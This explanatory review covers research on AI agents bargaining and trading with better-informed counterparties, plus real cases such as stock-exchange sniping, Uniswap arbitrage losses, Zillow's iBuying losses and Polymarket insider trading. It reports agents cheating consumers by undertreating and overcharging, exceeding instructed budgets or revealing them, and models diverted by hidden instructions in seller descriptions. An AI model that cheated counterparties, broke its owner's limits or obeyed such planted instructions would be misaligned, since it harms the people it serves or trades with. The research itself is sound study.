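For example, a seller has a cost of 30 and a buyer values the item at 70. If the seller asks 40 and the buyer bids 60, they trade at 50. But if each knows the other's figure, the seller may ask 60 and the buyer may bid 40, in which case they fail to trade and lose a joint gain of 40.

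The agents followed this pattern. With full disclosure, sellers run by all ten models set asking prices further above their costs, and buyers run by nine of the ten bid further below their values. The auction still paired the right buyers with the right sellers, but in many pairs the bid was now below the asking price, so no trade took place. An evaluator who scores only completed deals would miss these lost trades.

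In a smaller test with four models and 15 markets, Erdogan and colleagues gave the exact figures to only one side. In all four models, the informed side took a larger share of the gains than it did with rankings alone. This is consistent with theory but opposite to the result of the rice experiment.

A third game gives more evidence that current models can exploit what they know. Two agents swapped goods that each valued differently, so some swaps created more total gain than others. Both agents had the same information, and neither had special training for the game. In markets where the second agent had more scope to gain at the first one's expense, full disclosure led GPT-6 Sol agents to make more counteroffers that raised their own gain while shrinking the total, from an average of 0.63 per negotiation to 1.50. Compared with coarse disclosure, full disclosure raised the second agent's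 gain by 11.1% of the maximum total and lowered the first agent's by 22.5%.

In the same swapping game, however, exact information helped Claude Sonnet 5's agents find better swaps, which raised their total gains from 72.1% to 85.6% of the maximum.

### Agents that break their own limits

An agent can also lose its owner's money by ignoring instructions, as Zhu, Sun and colleagues found in *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025). They had nine models, all now old, buy and sell cars, electronics and property. Both sides knew the retail price, but only the seller knew the wholesale cost and only the buyer knew its budget. The budget was sometimes below the wholesale cost, in which case the right decision was to make no deal.

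DeepSeek-R1 got better prices when bargaining with GPT-3.5 than with another copy of itself. It paid 14% less as the buyer and received 2% more as the seller. These averages come from 39 cases that every pair of models completed. The average payment was about $1.4 million, so property sales probably dominate the averages.

Weaker models broke their price limits more often than stronger ones. Qwen2.5-7B exceeded its budget as a buyer in 11.8% of cases and sold below cost in 7.9%. For GPT-3.5 the figures were 6.3% and 5.8%. Among the stronger models, o3 still exceeded its budget in 2.7% of cases and GPT-4.1 in 2.2%.

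Some of the weaker buyers paid more than the retail price when their budgets allowed it. In the conversations Zhu and colleagues examined, this often happened after the seller asked about the budget and the buyer revealed it, despite an instruction not to do so unless necessary. The seller, now better informed, aimed for that figure, and the buyer agreed.

Buyers with larger budgets got smaller discounts even when they did not overpay, because they tended to accept any price below their budget. Average discounts were nearly nine percentage points smaller with the largest budget than with the smallest.

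None of these losses came from hidden defects in the goods. A test on random cases could find many of the losses, as long as it included some cases where no deal was worth making.

In the later tournament by Bergemann and colleagues, a third of the listings had no price that both sides should accept. Buyers broke their limits in at most 0.4% of these negotiations, and sellers broke theirs in 0% (o3) to 2.3% (GPT-4.1). Zhu and colleagues had tested the same two models, so newer models cannot explain the lower rates. The rates may be lower because Bergemann and colleagues told their agents to calculate the gain from each deal before agreeing to it, or because the agents made offers through a fixed command instead of in conversation.

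Newer models still vary in how reliably they stay within their limits. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* that GPT-5.4, when set to reason at length, never offered more than its budget in their main test. But in the bargaining game that Erdogan and colleagues ran, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to accept a loss-making offer in 8 of 90 negotiations when it knew nothing about the other side's value or cost, and in another 5 of 90 when it knew only whether a profitable price existed. In 11 of these 13 cases, it recommended rejecting the offer in its written explanation. One buyer tried to accept a price of 55 for an item worth 41.4 to it, while noting that it would lose 13.6. A software safeguard blocked the deals.

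### Are informed opponents weak, or only untrained?

Uninformed agents succeeded in the rice experiment, possibly because the models they faced were bad at using their extra information. Today's agents may therefore be fairly safe against better-informed counterparties, but this might last only until someone trains an opponent to maximize profit.

The results from Erdogan and colleagues count against a general claim that agents are safe against better-informed counterparties. Untrained models profited from knowing more than the other side, both when they made the only offer and in the auctions. An agent that did well against an informed opponent over six rounds might do badly in a market with different rules.

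The evidence that training removes the protection is suggestive but incomplete. Unlike the five larger or newer models, Qwen3-8B, which Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained, did not favour the uninformed side before training. The experiment shows that a small model can learn to take more from an untrained opponent, but it does not show that training can reverse that tendency in a model that had it.

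Liu and colleagues trained a larger, 30-billion-parameter model as a buyer. Against a GPT-5.4 seller, it earned an average reward of 0.41, where 1 means taking the whole surplus. A GPT-5.4 buyer earned 0.18 against the same seller. The trained buyer closed fewer deals, 75% compared with 91%, but made up for this with better prices. Neither side knew the other's limit, so the results are evidence about bargaining skill but provide little evidence about the use of private information.

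Training can also teach an agent to uncover information it was not given. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets*, trained a seller to negotiate with several buyers at once, each with a secret budget. The seller learned to probe for the buyers who could pay most, whereas untrained frontier models tended to focus on the highest early bid. A seller that starts out uninformed may therefore learn enough during the conversation to gain an advantage over the agent it is bargaining with.

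Training on profit does not always work so well. Bergemann and colleagues first trained Qwen3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters to imitate examples, which roughly doubled the models' share of the surplus but reduced the number of deals they made. Reinforcement learning then reversed the drop in deals, but some of the gain in surplus share was lost. Bergemann and colleagues blame the reward, which did not distinguish between sensibly walking away and accepting a bad deal.

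An opponent may not need training to worsen an AI agent's results. In the experiments with a single seller, a GPT-5.4 buyer earned an average reward of 0.40 from a seller with neutral instructions and almost exactly zero from one told to be unyielding. *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes* (2026) cites earlier work in which people exploited language-model negotiators through persistence and adversarial prompts, and in which models conceded when a person would have held out.

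An owner therefore has little reason to rely on informed opponents bargaining badly, since new rules, a few lines of instructions or some training can make them much tougher. The agent's own limit protects it more dependably. But in these experiments the researchers supplied that limit, and it was always correct. An agent that buys something of unknown quality has to estimate its limit, which exposes it to the winner's curse.

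## Experiments in buying and procurement when quality or demand is hidden

A buyer has particular trouble estimating its limit for credence goods, which are services it cannot fully judge even after receiving them. If a car runs again after a £900 repair, its owner still doesn't know whether a £200 repair would have been enough. The mechanic knows, but earns more from the £900 repair. Erlei and Meub (2026), in *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, simulated such a market with GPT-5.1 agents on both sides.

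### Experts who diagnose and sell

Each market had four experts and four consumers. Every consumer had a problem that was equally likely to be big or small, and only the experts could tell which. A cheap treatment cost the expert 2 and solved only small problems, while an expensive one cost 6 and solved both kinds. Treatment was worth 10 to the consumer if it solved the problem and nothing otherwise, but the consumer paid either way. Experts posted a price for each treatment, and consumers then either picked an expert or stayed out of the market and earned 1.6.

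An expert could cheat by undertreating (giving the cheap treatment for a big problem), overtreating (giving the expensive treatment for a small one) or overcharging (giving the cheap treatment at the expensive price). In a free market, all three were possible. Verifiability let consumers see which treatment they got, which ruled out overcharging. Liability required experts to solve the problem, which ruled out undertreatment.

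In theory, a profit-seeking expert in the free market gives everyone the cheap treatment and charges for the expensive one. The cheap treatment solves a consumer's problem only half the time, so it is worth 5 on average. Prices were whole numbers, so consumers who expect this should pay at most 3, which leaves them 2 on average.

Verifiability lets consumers predict an expert's behaviour from its markups (price minus cost). If an expert charges 4 for the cheap treatment and 7 for the expensive one, the markups are 2 and 1, so the expert earns more by giving everyone the cheap one. At prices of 3 and 7, both markups are 1 and the expert has no reason to cheat. Consumers then gain 5 on average instead of 2.

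### Consumers who looked only at prices

Erlei and Meub first ran single-round markets, 50 for each combination of rules and instructions. In the free market, experts planned to undertreat and overcharge whenever they could, whether they had no stated goal or were told to maximise their own payoff. Their average prices for the expensive treatment were 8 and 7 respectively, so a cheated consumer would have lost 3 or 2 on average. No consumer bought anything, so trade collapsed as it does in Akerlof's used-car market, but consumers avoided a loss.

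With verifiability, consumers made a clearer mistake. Experts with no stated goal charged 4 and 7 on average, and every consumer bought from them. The markups gave these experts a reason to undertreat, and they did. Consumers could therefore expect to gain only 1 from buying, compared with 1.6 from staying out.

Experts told to maximise their own payoff charged 5 and 9, with equal markups of 3. No consumer bought, although honest treatment would have left them a gain of 3. Erlei and Meub conclude that the consumers judged prices and ignored the incentives implied by the markups. The second case is weaker evidence for this than the first, because these experts mostly planned to cheat despite their equal markups, so the consumers were right not to buy, whatever their reasons.

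Liability brought every consumer into the market. Experts not instructed to consider others charged about 8 whichever treatment they gave, but they solved every problem, so consumers still gained 2. *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (2025) describes similar results from Erlei's earlier simulations, in which all consumers bought under liability and most types of expert overcharged them.

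### Cheating over sixteen rounds

When the same agents met for 16 rounds, experts cut their prices and most consumers entered the market, but cheating continued. The table shows how often experts undertreated big problems, alongside results from people who played almost the same game in a 2011 experiment by Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter.

| What consumers could see | People | GPT-5.1, no stated goal | GPT-5.1, maximise own payoff | GPT-5.1, care only about fairness |
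|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 73% | 100% | 100% | 2% |
| Which expert they had used | 64% | 87% | 100% | 5% |
| Which treatment they got | 53% | 100% | 97% | 0% |
| Both | 36% | 99% | 100% | 2% |

Among people, letting consumers see both halved the rate of undertreatment, but it made almost no difference among GPT-5.1 experts that had no instructions to be fair. Instructions to be fair nearly eliminated undertreatment, but a buyer cannot rely on them because the seller writes its own agent's instructions.

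Consumers' focus on price made honesty unprofitable. In the verifiable markets with payoff-maximising experts, consumers pushed the price of the cheap treatment down to about 3 and the price of the expensive treatment below 6. At these prices, a consumer who always gets the cheap treatment still gains about 2 on average, which is more than they would get by staying out of the market. But the expensive treatment costs the expert 6, so an honest expert would lose money on every big problem. If consumers had accepted a price of 7 for the expensive treatment, they could have gained 5.

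They also tended to choose the same expert, the cheapest one. In the free market without reputations, each expert who had any customers served on average about three of the four consumers, compared with 1.5 in the human experiment.

Fraud rates are safer to compare than earnings here. If half the problems are big and experts solve none of them, a market can generate at most 12 per round on average. In one condition where experts undertreated every big problem, the markets generated about 15, so their consumers probably had fewer big problems than the design intended. The results also come from a single model.

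### Used cars and false identities

Other models have done better at spotting bad sellers. *Agent Bazaar* (Karten, Crow and Jin, 2026) simulated a market in which 12 sellers offered used cars to 12 buyers over 50 rounds. One dishonest operator controlled some of the sellers and advertised poor cars as good ones. Buyers saw a description, a price and the seller's rating, but not the car's quality. When the rating of one of the operator's sellers fell below 30%, the operator replaced that seller with a new identity rated 80%.

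The buyers, Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, avoided most of the bad cars. When three of the 12 sellers were dishonest, those three took less than 5% of all revenue. When nine were dishonest, they took between 10% and 17%, although they controlled three-quarters of the listings.

Buyers could have avoided more bad purchases by using seller ratings consistently, since honest sellers kept nearly perfect ratings while dishonest ones fell to between 40% and 50%. With six dishonest sellers, Gemini buyers lost heavily overall. Instructions to check each listing's price and rating against its claims cut the dishonest sellers' share of revenue by about 30% and brought these buyers close to breaking even.

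Such checks work only if something in the listing looks wrong. In *E-Commerce Bench* (2026), a simulated year of running an online business, some fraudulent suppliers write exactly like ordinary ones. The agent discovers the fraud when the goods arrive, after it has paid.

### A buyer who knows its own demand

In procurement, the buyer may be the better-informed side. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026), a retailer's agent buys stock from a manufacturer's agent. Each unit costs 30 to make and sells to the public for 60. Average demand is equally likely to be 80 or 40 units, with a standard deviation of 10, and only the buyer knows which average applies. For up to ten rounds, the agents take turns proposing a quantity and a total payment.

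The best quantity is the average demand. One more unit would cost 30 and have an even chance of selling for 60, so extra stock beyond that point loses money. An order for 80 units creates a surplus of about 2,160 when demand is high, and an order for 40 creates about 960 when it is low. A buyer with high demand can gain by pretending demand is low, because the seller then expects less surplus to share.

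Liang and Xu compared the agents with a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, in which each side's strategy is the best reply to the other's and the seller uses Bayes' rule to infer demand from the buyer's offers. In this equilibrium, if the buyer makes the first offer, it reveals the level of demand and the seller accepts it at once. If the seller goes first, a high-demand buyer accepts the opening offer. A low-demand buyer rejects it and makes a counteroffer, which the seller accepts in the second round. Negotiations therefore last one round when the buyer starts and an average of 1.5 when the seller does, or 1.25 overall.

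The study covered 9,840 negotiations between nine models: GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-Max and two smaller or older models from each provider. The main results come from 2,160 negotiations in which each model played both sides. The agents agreed 98.9% of the time and created 95.4% of the possible surplus, but they took 2.98 rounds on average.

Liang and Xu told the agents that profits would shrink by a fixed factor with every round. If the factor is 0.9 for both sides, a deal in the third round is worth 81% of the same deal in the first. Depending on the factors, the agents lost between 21% and 34% of the possible surplus to delay.

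This loss comes partly from the experiment's design. Messages between agents take seconds, and Liang and Xu describe the shrinking profits as a stress test. When they removed the penalty for delay from the instructions, the agents took even longer, 4.02 rounds compared with 3.39 in the matching condition, and created about as much surplus as before. The extra rounds would hardly matter to an owner who loses nothing by waiting, but they could matter if each round needed a manager's approval.

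The sellers' opening offers help explain the delay. They averaged 60.5 units, about halfway between the two likely levels of demand and wrong for both. Buyers who went first asked for 77.8 units when demand was high and 41.6 when it was low, so their first offer usually revealed their demand. High-demand buyers imitated low-demand ones in only about 14% of their turns, according to an automated classification of their reasoning.

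The division of the surplus depended mostly on which side's profits shrank faster, but it also varied with the model's provider. When a model bargained with itself, buyers took an average of 40% of the surplus with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's. Liang and Xu did not run a version in which the seller also knew the demand, so these shares don't show how much the buyer's private knowledge was worth.

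### Contracts that one side should refuse

Liang and Xu also counted agreements that gave the buyer or the seller a negative expected profit, which the instructions told agents never to accept. The buyer's expected profit is 60 times expected sales, minus the payment. The seller's expected profit is the payment minus 30 per unit.

Overall, 6.5% of agreements failed this test. The rate was 0.0% for the three flagship models, 0.6% for the middle tier and 19.2% for the three weakest. Most of the failures came from GPT-4o-mini (a 36.2% failure rate) and Qwen2.5-14B (20.0%), the only two models that do not reason step by step before they answer. They are also the oldest, so the missing reasoning may not be the only cause. When flagships faced a model from another provider, three of 1,440 deals lost money for one side, all with Qwen3-Max as the seller.

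Buyers accepted losing terms more often than sellers, 5.1% of the time compared with 1.4%, although they were better informed. Their calculation was harder, because a seller only has to check that the payment covers 30 per unit, while a buyer has to account for the units it might not sell. Suppose a high-demand buyer can get 80 units for 4,700. Selling all of them would bring in 4,800, a profit of 100, but demand falls short of 80 about half the time. Expected revenue is therefore about 4,560, and the contract loses about 140 on average.

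These mistakes account for only 0.56 percentage points of lost total surplus, because an excessive payment mainly moves money from one side to the other. The owner on the losing side would still see a completed deal and an efficient quantity.

### Fast offers and long lists

An agent with many sellers to choose from also has to decide when to stop looking. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) simulated a market with 100 customer agents and 300 business agents. The customers wanted particular dishes from a restaurant, or jobs from a contractor, along with one or two extras such as outdoor seating. They could search a directory, question businesses and accept an offer. If a purchase lacked anything on the customer's list, the customer still paid for it but got no value from it.

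Bansal and colleagues tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5, and three smaller open-weight models. All of these models are now more than a year old. When customer agents started with the three best-matching businesses, several models came close to the best possible result.

But they usually took the first offer. First offers won between 60% and 100% of the time, while third offers almost never did. Bansal and colleagues describe this as a 10- to 30-fold advantage for speed over quality. *Magentic Marketplace*, Microsoft's online summary of the work, gives first-offer rates of 93.3% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 86.7% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, with third offers at 6.7% for both. These are all multiples of one-fifteenth, which suggests that each model made about 15 purchases and chose the third offer once. The preference for first offers is therefore clear, but its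 exact size is uncertain. The test also didn't show how much better the later offers were.

An agent that takes the first offer lets sellers decide which deal it gets. If a business's speed is unrelated to its quality, the agent gets average quality on average. It does worse if bad businesses answer faster, and any business that notices the agent takes the first offer can arrange to answer first.

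Raising the maximum number of search results from three to 100 reduced customers' total gains by 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4, by 44% with GPT-5 on its minimal reasoning setting, and by 4.3% with GPT-4o. Most models contacted only a few businesses however many they could see. Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted more than 100, but its customers' gains still fell, from about 1,700 to 1,350. Bansal and colleagues suggest that agents with longer lists contact more unsuitable businesses and accept the poor offers these businesses send early on.

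They also tested misleading claims and hidden instructions in business descriptions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected, but some other models sent all their payments to the manipulative business under the strongest attacks. These businesses fabricated information, which is a different threat from adverse selection.

Later studies have tested list order more than the order in which offers arrive. In *PriceBench*, Kireyev (2026) asked 28 models to choose between New York hotels, showing each pair in both orders. Five small or older models picked the first hotel at least 88% of the time, whatever it offered. The other 23 chose based on the hotels themselves. However, *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) found a strong bias towards earlier options among shopping agents. Kireyev's models saw all their options at once, so the results don't show whether a newer agent would wait for a better offer.

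### When a high deal rate is a warning

Hidden demand and hidden quality expose the uninformed side to different risks. The buyer's secret in Liang and Xu's contracts works like a private value, so a seller that never accepts less than 30 per unit may miss a better deal but cannot lose money.

Quality has common value. In Erlei and Meub's experiment, a consumer who pays an expert 4 gains 6 if the treatment works and loses 4 if it doesn't. Checking the price alone can't distinguish these cases, and a seller's willingness to accept a low price may itself be a sign of low quality, as in the winner's curse.

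A deal rate means different things under the two risks. In the supply experiment, every pair of agents could have signed a contract profitable to both, so each failed negotiation was a missed opportunity. But when some sellers offer bad goods, a careful buyer should sometimes walk away. In the used-car market, bids per round fell from about ten to six as the number of dishonest sellers rose from three to nine, because buyers passed on more of the suspicious listings.

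In the free market where they could recognise payoff-maximising experts from earlier rounds, GPT-5.1 consumers bought 78% of the time and kept buying from experts who undertreated every big problem. Over 16 rounds, the four consumers in a market earned a total of 55, compared with the 102 they would have earned by making no deals.

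## Losses of automated quoting in real markets

Programs have quoted prices for real money for years, and researchers have measured some of what they lose to better-informed counterparties. Most of these programs follow simple rules and contain no language model. Like an AI agent that buys or sells, they make standing offers that other people accept when it suits them. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (Aldridge, 2026), a survey that covers markets from high-frequency trading to marketplaces for AI agents, finds that whoever posts the price bears the adverse selection.

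Language-model agents now trade with real money too. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (2026) describes 3,505 user-funded accounts, each run by a Qwen3-235B agent, over 21 days in early 2026. But the clearest measurements of losses to better-informed counterparties come from simpler programs.

### Stale quotes on stock exchanges

Suppose a dealer offers to sell a share at 101, and a jump in share-index futures in Chicago then raises the share's value to 103. The dealer sends a message to cancel the offer, but other firms have seen the same jump and send orders to buy at 101. The exchange handles messages one at a time, so the dealer avoids the trade only if the cancellation comes first. Otherwise the dealer sells a share worth 103 for 101. If the dealer and four rivals are equally fast, the dealer cancels in time one time in five, and a slower dealer never does.

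Traders call this sniping, or latency arbitrage. Snipers act on public information while the old offer still stands, unlike the insiders in Glosten and Milgrom's model, who have private information.

Ordinary market data don't show these races, because an order that arrives too late doesn't appear in the exchange's list of offers. *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021) instead uses the London Stock Exchange's full message records, which Britain's financial regulator used its legal powers to obtain. These records include the exchange's replies to firms that were too late to trade or cancel. They cover about 2.2 billion messages for the shares of 350 large companies over 43 trading days in 2015, with times accurate to a millionth of a second.

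Aquilina and colleagues counted a race when at least two users tried to trade against or cancel the same offer at almost the same moment, and at least one succeeded and one failed. At least one of the users had to be trying to trade.

The average share in the FTSE 100, the index of Britain's largest companies, had 537 races a day, about one a minute. The winner most often beat the first loser by 5 to 10 millionths of a second. The average race was worth about £2, and in about a fifth of races the winner's trade showed a loss one second later. But races accounted for 22% of trading volume in these shares.

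Six firms won 82% of the races. Of the offers taken in races, these firms took about 80% but had posted only 42%, so much of the money went to them from other firms.

Dealers recover the cost from their other customers. Measured against prices shortly afterwards, firms whose offers were taken in races lost money on average, even if they were among the fastest. They made a modest profit on trades outside races. Race profits equalled 0.53 basis points (hundredths of a percent) of the value traded outside races. Investors paid an average spread of just over 3 basis points, so Aquilina and colleagues estimate that eliminating these races would cut the cost of trading by 17%.

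"Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading 'Arms Race'" estimates that races to trade on or cancel outdated quotes are worth about £60 million a year in Britain and $5 billion in stock markets worldwide. The worldwide figure is much less certain because it is extrapolated from nine weeks of data from one exchange. It ranges from $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion depending on how a race is defined.

The data are also more than ten years old, and few researchers can repeat the study. *Packets, Transactions and Queues* (2026) examines orders on the Chicago exchange CME that arrive within millionths of a second of one another. The leading explanation for this timing is that traders are racing each other, but CME's public data omit the failed attempts that would confirm it.

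An AI agent that needs several seconds to reconsider a price is a slow dealer by these standards. The delay matters little if the agent sells office chairs, whose value barely changes in a day, but a lot if it quotes for something with a fast-moving market price. A quote can match the market price when the agent makes it and still lose money because it stays open while the price moves. A test that compares the two only when the quote is made will miss this problem.

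### Trading pools that quote by formula

Some dealers never update their quotes. On Uniswap, a trading system on the Ethereum blockchain, anyone can deposit a pair of assets in a shared pool and earn a share of the trading fees. A formula sets the price based on what the pool holds. In the simplest type, a constant-product pool, the product of the two assets' quantities must stay the same after every trade, ignoring fees.

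Suppose a pool holds 100 units of the cryptocurrency ether and 200,000 dollars. (Instead of dollars, real pools hold a token designed to be worth a dollar, such as USDC.) The product of the two amounts is 20 million, and the pool's price for ether is 200,000/100 = 2,000 dollars.

Ether now rises by 5% to 2,100 dollars on large exchanges such as Binance, while the pool still quotes 2,000. An arbitrageur, a trader who profits from price differences between markets, buys ether from the pool until its price reaches 2,100. The pool then holds 97.59 ether and 204,939 dollars. The arbitrageur paid 4,939 dollars for 2.41 ether worth 5,061, and so gained 122. If ether had fallen by 5% instead, the arbitrageur would have sold ether to the pool and gained 128.

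*Automated Market Making and Loss-Versus-Rebalancing* (Milionis, Moallemi and colleagues, 2022) measures this cost by comparing the pool with a portfolio that makes the same trades at the exchange's prices. In the example, the portfolio sells 2.41 ether at 2,100 dollars and ends up 122 dollars ahead of the pool. Both hold the same amount of ether throughout, so the comparison leaves out gains and losses from changes in ether's price.

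The size of the loss depends on volatility. Let the pool hold x units of ether at a price P, and let V be its total value. The formula keeps half the value in ether, so xP = V/2. Now let the price rise by a small fraction r:

- The pool's holding of ether is proportional to 1/√P, so it falls by a fraction of about r/2. The pool therefore sells about xr/2 units.
- The average selling price is about halfway between the old price and the new one, so the pool gets about rP/2 too little for each unit.
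- The loss is (xr/2) × (rP/2) = xPr²/4 = Vr²/8.

A fall in price gives the same result, because r is squared. Over a day, the squared price changes add up to σ² on average, where σ is the daily volatility, so the expected daily loss is σ²/8 of the pool's value. Milionis and colleagues prove this for a model in which the price moves smoothly and arbitrageurs trade continuously without paying fees.

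With a daily volatility of 5%, the loss is

0.05²/8 = 0.0003125,

or about 0.03% of the pool's value a day. For the pool in the example, which is worth 400,000 dollars, that is 125 dollars. Over a year at the same volatility, it comes to about 11% of the pool's value, before fees. If volatility doubles, the loss quadruples.

A newer version of Uniswap lets depositors offer to trade only within a price range they choose. They can then support the same trades with less money, but their loss in dollars stays the same while the price is within the range, so it can be a far higher percentage of their deposit.

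Snipers and arbitrageurs use current market prices, which anyone can look up later. Milionis and colleagues point out that this makes losses to these traders much easier to calculate than losses to an insider who knows something about future prices. The owner of an agent that quotes prices for a traded asset could use the asset's volatility to estimate the loss from slow updates before the agent makes any deals.

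### Whether fees cover the loss

Milionis and colleagues measured one pool, the constant-product pool for ether and USDC on the older Uniswap v2, from August 2021 to July 2022. Fees exceeded losses to arbitrageurs by about 8% of the pool's value. Depositors still had an average annual return of −6.2%, but only because ether lost value.

The pool therefore made a profit as a dealer but was still a bad investment. Movements in the price of ether caused 99.991% of the variance in depositors' returns, so total profit was almost useless for judging the pool's quotes. Milionis and colleagues estimate that using total returns to study fees and arbitrage losses with the same precision would require more than 11,000 times as much data.

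Fees also deter some arbitrage. With a fee of 0.3%, an arbitrageur gains nothing until the pool's price is more than about 0.3% out of date. *Optimal Dynamic Fees for Automated Market Makers* (2026) gives a formula from later work by Milionis and colleagues for the chance that a new block of transactions contains a profitable arbitrage:

1 / (1 + f√(2λ/σ²)),

where f is the fee and λ is the number of blocks per day. Ethereum adds a block every 12 seconds, or 7,200 a day. With a fee of 0.3% and a volatility of 5%, the chance is about 12%. The loss shrinks roughly in proportion, from 0.031% of the pool's value a day to about 0.004%.

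Real prices jump, however, and a jump can exceed the fee at once. *Where Does MEV Really Come From?* (2026) allows for jumps and estimates that arbitrage profits are orders of magnitude larger than the smooth-price models predict. (MEV, or maximal extractable value, is the profit that people can make by choosing which blockchain transactions go through and in what order.)

Recent measurements show large transfers to arbitrageurs, but they disagree about whether depositors still profit overall. *Measuring CEX-DEX Extracted Value and Searcher Profitability* (2025) estimates that 19 major arbitrageurs extracted $233.8 million in 7.2 million trades between centralised exchanges (CEX) and blockchain-based ones (DEX), about $32 per trade. Three of them took about three-quarters of the total. *Not All LPs Are Equal* (2026) reports that Fritsch and Canidio found arbitrage losses greater than fees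 in many of the largest Uniswap pools. In the model from *A Dynamic Equilibrium Model for Automated Market Makers* (2026), fees alone do not cover depositors' losses to informed arbitrageurs.

*How Much Screening Buys a Second?* finds that depositors in the Uniswap pools it examines lost most of the posted fee to stale quotes at the moment of the trade. Measured against the market price at that moment, they kept 45% of the fee in one pool, 14% in another and only 1% to 3% in the rest. Price movements in the five seconds after a trade cost them only 0.2% to 5.3% of the fee. Neither measure includes losses from slower price changes.

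### Companies that make instant offers for homes

Snipers and arbitrageurs use public prices, but a home seller may know things about the house that are in no database. Instant buyers, or iBuyers, are companies that use algorithms to make quick offers for homes, which they then resell. Buchak, Matvos and colleagues studied them in *Why is Intermediating Houses So Difficult?* (2022), using data from 2013 to 2018. They found that iBuyers earned a spread of about 5%, and that a simple formula based on each home's features explained most of their pricing. iBuyers preferred places where homes sold quickly and automated valuations were accurate.

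Buchak and colleagues conclude that a company making fast offers on homes leaves out features that are hard to put into an algorithm, which exposes it to adverse selection. Inspecting every home in person would reduce the problem but slow down the offers, and speed is the company's main selling point.

An invented example shows how a 5% spread can disappear. A company's algorithm values a group of similar houses at $300,000 each. Their true values are spread evenly from $270,000 to $330,000 because of things like damp or noisy neighbours, which the owners know about. The company offers $285,000 for each house. Owners will give up $9,000 for a quick sale, so they accept if their house is worth $294,000 or less. The houses the company buys are worth $282,000 on average, so it loses an average of $3,000 on each before costs. If it had tested its offer on a random sample of houses, it would have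 expected to gain $15,000 on each.

If the valuations were never off by more than 3%, the true values would range from $291,000 to $309,000, and the company would gain $7,500 per house with the same offer. It would also buy fewer houses, because 17% of owners would accept instead of 40%, so rapid growth in this example is a sign of bad valuations.

A company can protect itself by lowering its offers, but it then loses customers. According to a Columbia Business School article by one of the study's co-authors, a valuation error of just above 5% can attract enough owners of problem homes to make instant buyers' market share collapse. Buchak and colleagues suggest that dealers have historically handled more cars than homes because cars are more alike, easier to price and easier to move to where buyers are.

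### What went wrong at Zillow

On 2 November 2021, the American property website Zillow announced that it was closing Zillow Offers, its programme for buying and reselling homes, and cutting about a quarter of its workforce. Zillow (2021) reported that its homes division lost $422 million before tax in the third quarter. This included a write-down of about $304 million because it had paid more for homes than it now expected to sell them for. Michigan Public (2021) reported that the company bought 9,680 homes that quarter and sold only 3,032. The write-down equals about $31,000 for each home bought that quarter, or roughly 8% of the average price of the homes it sold.

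Zillow's chief executive, Rich Barton, blamed the unpredictability of home prices. The company's announcement did not mention sellers' knowledge, although these losses are often cited as a case of adverse selection. In a statement quoted in ZDNet's *Zillow says difficulty of forecasting, huge capital need felled home buying business*, the company added that the programme would have needed too much capital and produced too low a return. Zillow also could not renovate and resell homes quickly enough, which left it exposed for longer to any fall in prices.

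A company that forecasts prices too high for a whole city, or resells homes after prices have fallen, would lose money even if sellers knew nothing special about their homes. Adverse selection is the additional loss that occurs because the homes the company buys are worse than similar homes it does not buy.

Comparing the company's purchases with similar homes that other owners sold in the same area and months could separate these causes. Suppose the forecast for both groups was $300,000, the other homes sold for $290,000, and the company's sold for $282,000. Forecasting and the market would then explain $10,000 of the shortfall, and selection could explain the other $8,000. The totals Zillow published do not allow this comparison.

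The causes can also overlap. If an algorithm overvalues a whole neighbourhood, owners can compare its offers with recent sales nearby and notice that the offers are generous. They then know something about the company's errors, even if nothing is wrong with their homes.

Part of Zillow's loss looks more like sniping than a lemons problem. Zillow expected to lose another $240 million to $265 million in the fourth quarter, mainly on homes it had not yet bought. It had homes under contract, presumably at prices it now considered too high, and the sellers could hold it to those prices.

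Buchak and colleagues published a first version of their study in December 2020. One of them, Amit Seru, later told Stanford GSB that Zillow's failure was no surprise. Their results show that sellers' knowledge limits this kind of business. Their data end in 2018, so the study cannot show how much of Zillow's loss in 2021 came from adverse selection.

Opendoor, which still buys homes this way, has tried both wider spreads and better information. In its *Shareholder Letter 2Q25* (2025), the company reported that it had widened its spreads to manage risk in a volatile market and had bought fewer homes as a result. A quarter later, in its *OPEN Q3 2025 Earnings Call* (2025), it announced narrower spreads and a new inspection process, which it described as a way to avoid adverse selection. Owners record video in an app, an AI system uses the video to describe the home's condition, and a standard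 inspection checks the description.

Early in 2026, Opendoor (2026) reported that homes it had held for a long time had fallen from half of its stock to a tenth, and that its margin on resales was the highest in nearly two years. Faster sales and a different choice of homes could also explain these results, so they are only weak evidence that the inspections reduced adverse selection.

### Insiders in prediction markets

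On prediction markets such as Polymarket, people trade shares that pay $1 if an event happens and nothing otherwise. In the hours before the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, six new accounts bought shares that would pay out if a strike happened by that date. They bought some for as little as 10 cents and made about $1.2 million. One account began buying 71 minutes before the news broke, when the market price implied a 17% chance of a strike. Anyone with a standing offer to sell at 17 cents would have lost 83 cents on each share sold.

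Mitts and Ofir (2026), in *From Iran to Taylor Swift*, searched for similar trading in more than 93,000 Polymarket markets from February 2024 to February 2026. They scored each trader's activity in each market on five signals: bet size relative to other traders' bets, bet size relative to the trader's own usual bets, profit, timing before the event, and how one-sided the bets were. They flagged 210,718 trader-market pairs, with a 69.9% win rate and about $143 million in unusual profits, which they regard as transfers from uninformed participants.

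Profit is one of the five signals, so the search selects for winners, which partly explains the high win rate. Mitts and Ofir acknowledge that some cases may be coincidences or parts of larger strategies whose losing bets they could not see. But they think the true total is higher, because they left out small positions and could not detect insiders who kept their bets modest.

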